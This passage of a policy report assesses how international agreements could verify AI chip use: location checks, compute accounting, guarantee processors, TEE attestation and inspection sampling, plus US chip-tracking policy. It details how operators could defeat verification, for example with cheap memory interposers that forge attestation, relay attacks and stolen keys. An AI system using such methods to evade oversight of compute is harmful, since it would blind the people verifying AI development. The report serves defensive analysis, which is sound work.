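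Brass and Aarne, who studied the method in detail, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years, according to Ansari. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from mainland China, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

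The method locates the key that signed the reply. Scher and Thiergart say the main security issue is protecting that key, because anyone who extracts it can sign replies from an approved location while the chip is somewhere else.

### Accounting for every chip

To show that a training run stayed below a limit, a verifier has to know about all the chips that took part. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching the limit takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or about 29 days with 10,000 chips.

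Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms enough of the entries, and both sides check that the remaining chip-hours couldn't have produced a forbidden model.

| Chips in the agreement | Chip-hours in a year | Share the verifier has to account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 million | 92% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 99.2% |
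| 1,000,000 | 8.8 billion | 99.92% |

If there are a million chips, repairs and idle time alone could exceed the 0.08% that may go unexplained, so the verifier would need evidence about them too. This assumes a cheat could combine spare hours from many sites into one run. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it's unclear whether this approach can keep up with the most advanced training.

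Confirming an entry is also difficult. The verifier could rerun part of the declared work and compare the results, but the two sides would need a data centre that they both trusted with the developer's secrets.

Another approach makes large training runs impractical instead of counting them. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but limit each group's connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough to send a model's answers to users but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training. This approach requires physical access to the equipment but not access to the developer's code.

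Even a perfect count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers can transfer abilities from a large model to a small one and can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it.

### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to meter training but the least resistant to cheating, because they were made for debugging and firmware can access them. NVIDIA's profiling tools turn off much of their tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. A regulator would probably need a separate counter that the chip's owner can't alter and that reveals only the total.

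Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal by Petrie and colleagues, would put a second chip, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would monitor all the instructions and data going in or out. It could count operations, hash the training data and save samples of the AI chip's memory to compare with the declared work. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking the AI chip from communicating with chips outside an approved group. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

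Unlike a TPM, the guarantee processor would have access to the AI chip's work. Petrie and colleagues recommend making the processor's designs open source so that several governments could inspect them. But all the chip's traffic would pass through the processor, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

Petrie has also proposed building thousands of small security blocks into the AI chip. Each block would allow a set amount of computing, then disable part of the chip unless it received a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for protection against physical attacks.

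### How ready the proposals are

Ansari rates each mechanism from the published literature and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Deployable now | Scher and Thiergart agree that it could start immediately |
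| Location checks by response time | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strongly tamper-resistant hardware | Brass and Aarne call the software version feasible and fairly cheap |
| Attesting workloads with TEEs | Requires R&D to meet the needs of governments | Asad and Grunseid ran the commercial version on eight GPUs |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Aarne and colleagues expect 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
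| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to retrofit in under two years |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart published an estimate of how long the flexHEG work would take, but they did not predict that anyone would do it. Ansari still found no prototype 17 months later. Petrie and colleagues themselves expect that strong physical security could take several years.

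The mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that until these mechanisms improve, governments could often use inspections instead, though inspections would require much more political cooperation.

### What NVIDIA ships, and what Congress may require

In December 2025, NVIDIA described its new software for monitoring GPU fleets as "opt-in" and said customers would install it themselves. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. According to NVIDIA's introduction, it checks each GPU's firmware against the reference values daily or on request, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Older Hopper GPUs, including the H100, get monitoring without attestation. The software also estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers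 to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) outside the United States. They will use it to show US export-control auditors which chips they have and where. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and the announcement doesn't extend the requirement to other customers.

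Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Like the counts of PCs with a TPM, that number doesn't show how many devices pass attestation or how often an auditor looks at the results.

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

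Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it was not yet law on 4 December.

The Act may not lead to much attestation. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. That wording seems to rule out flexHEG for now. The department could choose either signed location replies or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very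 short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Malaysia would pass every location check even while a Chinese company rented it. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. NVIDIA now reportedly asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips to them, a paperwork check that involves no attestation.

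## Could attestation from AI chips withstand an owner who wants to cheat?

Unlike a ministry checking its own laptops, the operator of a data centre under an AI agreement may want the verifier to receive false answers. The operator owns the machines, controls their software, has plenty of time and can practise on spares. An operator backed by a government may also have semiconductor laboratories and the power to keep its staff quiet.

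Ansari divides the possible cheats into three groups and sets a standard of protection for each.

| Who wants to cheat | Likely methods | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding costs or reporting duties | Mostly software, such as altered firmware or disguised workloads | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-funded groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips, with tools anyone can buy | Cheating costs more than complying |
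| States | Editing circuits in a laboratory, or planting a backdoor in the supply chain | Tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find |

Ansari expects companies that cheat to rely mainly on software attacks. But researchers have recently shown that almost any company could afford physical attacks on server processors.

### Attacks on protected memory

A server's TEE encrypts the data that the processor stores in separate memory modules. An earlier design for desktop processors could protect 512 MB. To raise this to a terabyte, the designers of the server versions gave up some protections. Encrypting the same data at the same place in memory now always gives the same result, and the processor can't tell whether the data it reads back is current.

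Researchers exploited these weaknesses with interposers fitted between the processor and its memory, similar to the boards others have used on the wires to a TPM. In September 2025, a team at the Belgian university KU Leuven disclosed Battering RAM, which attacks Intel and AMD servers using a $50 device, according to The Hacker News (2025). WireTap, another attack disclosed that month, extracted a signing key from an Intel server in under 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel's verification software accepted false quotes signed with that key.

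Both attacks worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas an earlier estimate had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's system rated as trusted. With the key, they could sign a report describing any software without running it in a TEE.

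This also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. A verifier relies on the processor's report to link the GPU to the protected virtual machine that uses it. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI workloads with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did not extract a key from the GPU, so its report was still good evidence that a real GPU existed somewhere, but not of what software the GPU was running or which machine it was in.

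In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On an Intel server, this let them replace the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of an approved one. The processor then signed the false measurement with its real key, so they didn't need to steal one. Intel's stronger memory protection mode doesn't prevent this forgery. An owner who wants to deceive a verifier would likewise be attacking their own virtual machine.

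| Attack | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | $50 | Protected data on servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000 | A signing key from an Intel server with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from an up-to-date Intel server with DDR5 memory |
| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts | A false measurement, signed by a genuine Intel server with DDR5 memory |

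The prices leave out the researchers' skill and development time, which cost far more than the parts. But The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop team is publishing its board designs and attack code, so others won't have to repeat most of that work. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which might have revealed them. DDRop's interposer runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

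Some attacks don't require anyone to open the server. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that can forge valid attestation reports. The attacker has to control the hypervisor, the program that manages the server's virtual machines, as a data centre's operator normally does. Manufacturers can often block software attacks with an update, so the memory attacks are probably the more lasting problem.

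### What the manufacturers leave out

AMD does not plan a fix for the TEE.fail attack because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its response of 28 October 2025, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day. Intel also told the researchers that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so the researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

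The exclusion makes sense for a bank that rents a protected virtual machine from a large cloud company. The bank mainly wants protection from other customers, intruders and the occasional dishonest administrator, and the cloud company guards its own buildings. In compute verification, however, the organisation that guards the building is the one under suspicion, so the manufacturers make no promise about the attacks that would worry a verifier most.

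NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar gap. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Manufacturers can build in more protection. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is protecting the back of the silicon against tampering, apparently in its Versal chips rather than its AI accelerators.

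The usual remedy so far has been to check who is responsible for the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that ordinary attestation gives no details of a machine's surroundings. Engineers at Intel therefore proposed a signed statement naming a server's owner, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets this out as a draft standard. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a version that works with several manufacturers' processors. The responsible organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check takes a few milliseconds.

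Sakurai's design assumes that the organisation is trustworthy and that attackers can't reach its machines. A certificate from the operator of a suspect data centre would be worthless. The staff of an international inspectorate could see each machine and issue its certificate instead, but the inspectorate would have to make sure nobody tampered with the machines between visits. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of independent organisations, already does something like this. Its members may check a machine's location in person or fit the machine with a tamper-evident radio tag, and they vote on whether to add it to a shared register. Sakurai describes these measures as costly, but governments that distrust each other would probably want most of them.

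### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

An operator can also mislead a verifier with accurate evidence. A verifier often checks a TEE while setting up an encrypted connection to it, by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The evidence shows that a genuine TEE is running the right software, but in many systems it doesn't reliably show that the connection ends inside that TEE. In those systems, an attacker in the middle can relay the evidence and receive the data on another machine.

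*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) analysed seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection. None of them prevented relaying, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), and the affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Sardar (2026) told a conference in April that a security firm's extensive audit had not caught the problem.

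NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes the flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract a short-lived private key from the server, for example through physical access. This is hard for an outsider but much easier for the owner. No patch was available when NIST published the entry in March 2026.

Suppose two governments agree to run a secret safety test on a model inside a TEE. If the operator can relay the connection, it can read the test questions on another machine, forward them to the genuine TEE, and return the TEE's answers, so nothing looks wrong. The developer may then train the model on the questions before the next test.

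Relaying is less of a threat to checks on a chip's location, because a relay adds delay, and a longer delay only makes the chip seem farther away. A chip in Singapore could answer in place of one in Shenzhen only if the verifier didn't check which chip's key had signed the reply.

Researchers are working on better ways to tie attestation to the connection. Sardar and colleagues favour attesting after the connection is set up. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking that each connection's key was created inside the TEE, and holding back outgoing data until that check succeeds. Neither approach would do much against an owner who can read the connection's key from the TEE's memory.

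### Why a stolen key can be worse than an opened machine

An owner who extracts a server's attestation key can use any computer to sign reports, as with a stolen TPM key, and doesn't have to keep a modified machine running. The original server can go back into its rack with nothing inside it for an inspector to find.

The damage from a stolen attestation key depends on how carefully the verifier tracks machines' identities. TEE manufacturers tie each key to one processor's identifier, so a forged report still identifies the machine the key came from. A verifier with a register of machines would notice a thousand reports signed with one stolen key, because they would all carry the same identity.

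| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for every chip | Using one stolen key to imitate a whole fleet | Theft of many keys, or a flaw that exposes every key of one model |
| Looking for duplicates | The same identity reporting from two places | A copy of the key that reports while the real chip stays silent |
| Revocation | Further use of a key known to be stolen | A theft that nobody has discovered |

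The hardest case is a silent chip, a GPU whose key the operator has moved to an ordinary computer in the approved data centre. That computer can answer every location check while the GPU goes abroad or works on an undeclared training run, and the verifier still receives one report from one identity, as expected. No published attack described here has extracted a GPU's key, but a verifier relying on location checks would have to assume that nobody can do so.

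Revocation is also slow. Sakurai notes that someone has to report a compromised machine to the manufacturer, which may then take time to revoke its key. On some processors, the attestation key changes with every security update, so an outsider's stolen copy eventually goes out of date, but the owner still has the machine and can extract the new key.

A fault in how a manufacturer generates its keys would be worse still, because an attacker might then obtain many keys without opening any machines, as with the Infineon chips affected by ROCA.

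### Making tampering visible

Verification may work even if the chips can be broken into. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes between covert adversaries, who want to cheat without being caught, and overt ones, who don't mind being caught. Tamper-evident enclosures are enough against a covert adversary, provided that nobody can open a large number of them unnoticed. An overt adversary could rip the enclosures off, so if the agreement restricts how the chips may be used in future, the enclosures must also disable the chips when someone breaks in.

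Nuclear inspections rest on similar reasoning. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't stop a government from diverting nuclear material, but it tries to make sure others find out. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise requires only that nobody can secretly disable a chip's secure boot, and treats confidential computing as helpful but not essential.

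*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests deriving the chip's encryption key from physical measurements of its enclosure. If someone drills into the enclosure, the measurements change and the chip can no longer recover its secrets. This works even with the power off, whereas many existing enclosures need a battery to detect a break-in.

AI chips have some advantages over office computers when the owner wants to cheat. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023, so a complete register of AI chips is more realistic than one of PCs. Large AI data centres also contain thousands of nearly identical servers, so an inspector who knows what the inside of one should look like has a good chance of spotting an extra board. But an attack that works on one server will probably work on all the others.

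Ansari argues that even a state couldn't practically edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and that a backdoor added during design or manufacturing is the more serious threat. That seems right for attacks that need a semiconductor laboratory, but it is much less convincing for the memory attacks. A thousand GPUs fit into 125 servers of eight, and 125 DDRop boards would cost about $20,000 in parts. Even at an hour per server, a few technicians could install them in a week or two.

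### How many machines would inspectors have to open?

Inspectors don't need to examine every machine. If a fraction p of the machines has been altered, and inspectors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered machine is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

Suppose 1% of the machines have been altered. The chance that any one inspection finds an unaltered machine is 0.99, and the chance that 300 in a row do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 inspections have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered machine. The size of the fleet makes almost no difference, as long as it is much larger than 300.

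One per cent of a fleet can be enough for a serious violation. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, that is 1,000 GPUs. If they could work together at the speed assumed in the previous section, they would reach 10^25 operations in about nine and a half months. In a fleet of a million, 1,000 GPUs would be only 0.1%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 inspections for the same chance of finding one.

The formula also assumes that every inspection of an altered machine reveals the tampering. If an inspection reveals it only with probability d, then p becomes p × d.

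| Chance that an inspection reveals the tampering | Chance that 300 inspections catch the cheat | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Inspectors could have close to no chance of detecting some of the published attacks. KU Leuven (2025) announced that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace". An owner who has extracted a key no longer needs the interposer used in the attack, and one who still needs it may be able to remove it before the inspectors arrive. Inspections would therefore have to come with almost no notice, or cameras would have to record the racks between visits.

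Repeating an inspection helps only if the earlier ones missed the tampering by chance. Inspectors who look only for extra boards will miss a change inside the chip every time. To find such a change, they might have to cut chips open in a laboratory and compare them with known good ones, which destroys expensive hardware. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests, but the framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

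False alarms are a problem too. If 1% of machines have been altered, a sample of 300 will include about three of them. If the inspection also wrongly flags 1% of the intact machines, it will produce about three false accusations. These could do real damage between two governments that already distrust each other, so inspectors would need a second test to settle disputed cases.

The sample also has to come from a complete list of the owner's chips, because sampling at a declared data centre will not find chips that the owner never declared.

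### Evidence that doesn't come from the chip

A verifier can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's keys. Data centres already meter their electricity, and large training runs draw high power for long periods. Classifiers have used power, network traffic and similar signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the users in those tests were cooperative, and Ansari found no systematic tests against people trying to disguise their workloads. Power use alone also doesn't distinguish training from other workloads such as climate modelling, and an operator who lies about what declared chips are doing may not use any extra electricity.

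*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding the need for trusted AI chips by adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres. This equipment could in principle be built from off-the-shelf components. Confidential data would stay inside the building, and only information agreed in advance would leave it. Guards and inspectors would make sure that the equipment was wired correctly, but would not have to examine the silicon. The design uses seals and signing keys, though never as the only defence. Nobody has yet built the design or attacked it in a laboratory.

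*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers the hardest case, where both the operator and the verifier are hostile states. It calls for a tamper-evident record of each AI workload, because a total count of operations reveals too little about what the operator was doing. Such a record addresses the threat better than attestation alone.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews can also provide evidence of almost any kind of violation, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. They are probably most useful against large schemes, because hundreds of technicians are less likely to keep a secret than five.

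### Usable soon, or unfit against states?

Some people who work on AI governance think TEEs are nearly ready. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes the technology as "maturing just in time". Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software, but current ones can run ordinary programs. The main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced an output, makes the model run several orders of magnitude slower.

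An article in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving verification is already possible, and describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The parties could inspect the code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration is good evidence that the software works and that organisations can agree on a procedure, but weak evidence that the method would withstand cheating, because everyone involved presumably wanted it to succeed.

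Scher and Thiergart, who also wrote their report at MIRI, are more cautious. They assume that well-resourced states will try to get around the checks and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to stop them. They wrote this in November 2024, and the memory attacks described here, which all came later, have strengthened their case.

Much of this disagreement is about whom the verifier has to catch. Ansari rates attestation built on commercial TEEs as a near-term option, but thinks a version that can resist states with physical access still needs research. Attestation combined with a register of chips and a few surprise visits could work fairly soon for a cloud company that wants to keep its export licences, because the company risks losing its supply of GPUs if an inspector finds a single altered server. A state may accept that risk, and can protect the people who altered the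 server.

The optimists' case is weaker for claims that depend on the processor's report, because DDRop can falsify that report with $159 worth of parts. Claims about which program ran usually depend on this report. A claim that a genuine GPU is in a certain region is safer for now, because it depends on a key inside the GPU that none of these attacks has reached.

Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. They wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they also looked at equipment that could be added to existing chips. Governments that reach an agreement before this hardware is ready would have to rely on today's chips and compensate with inspectors, cameras and access to the buildings.
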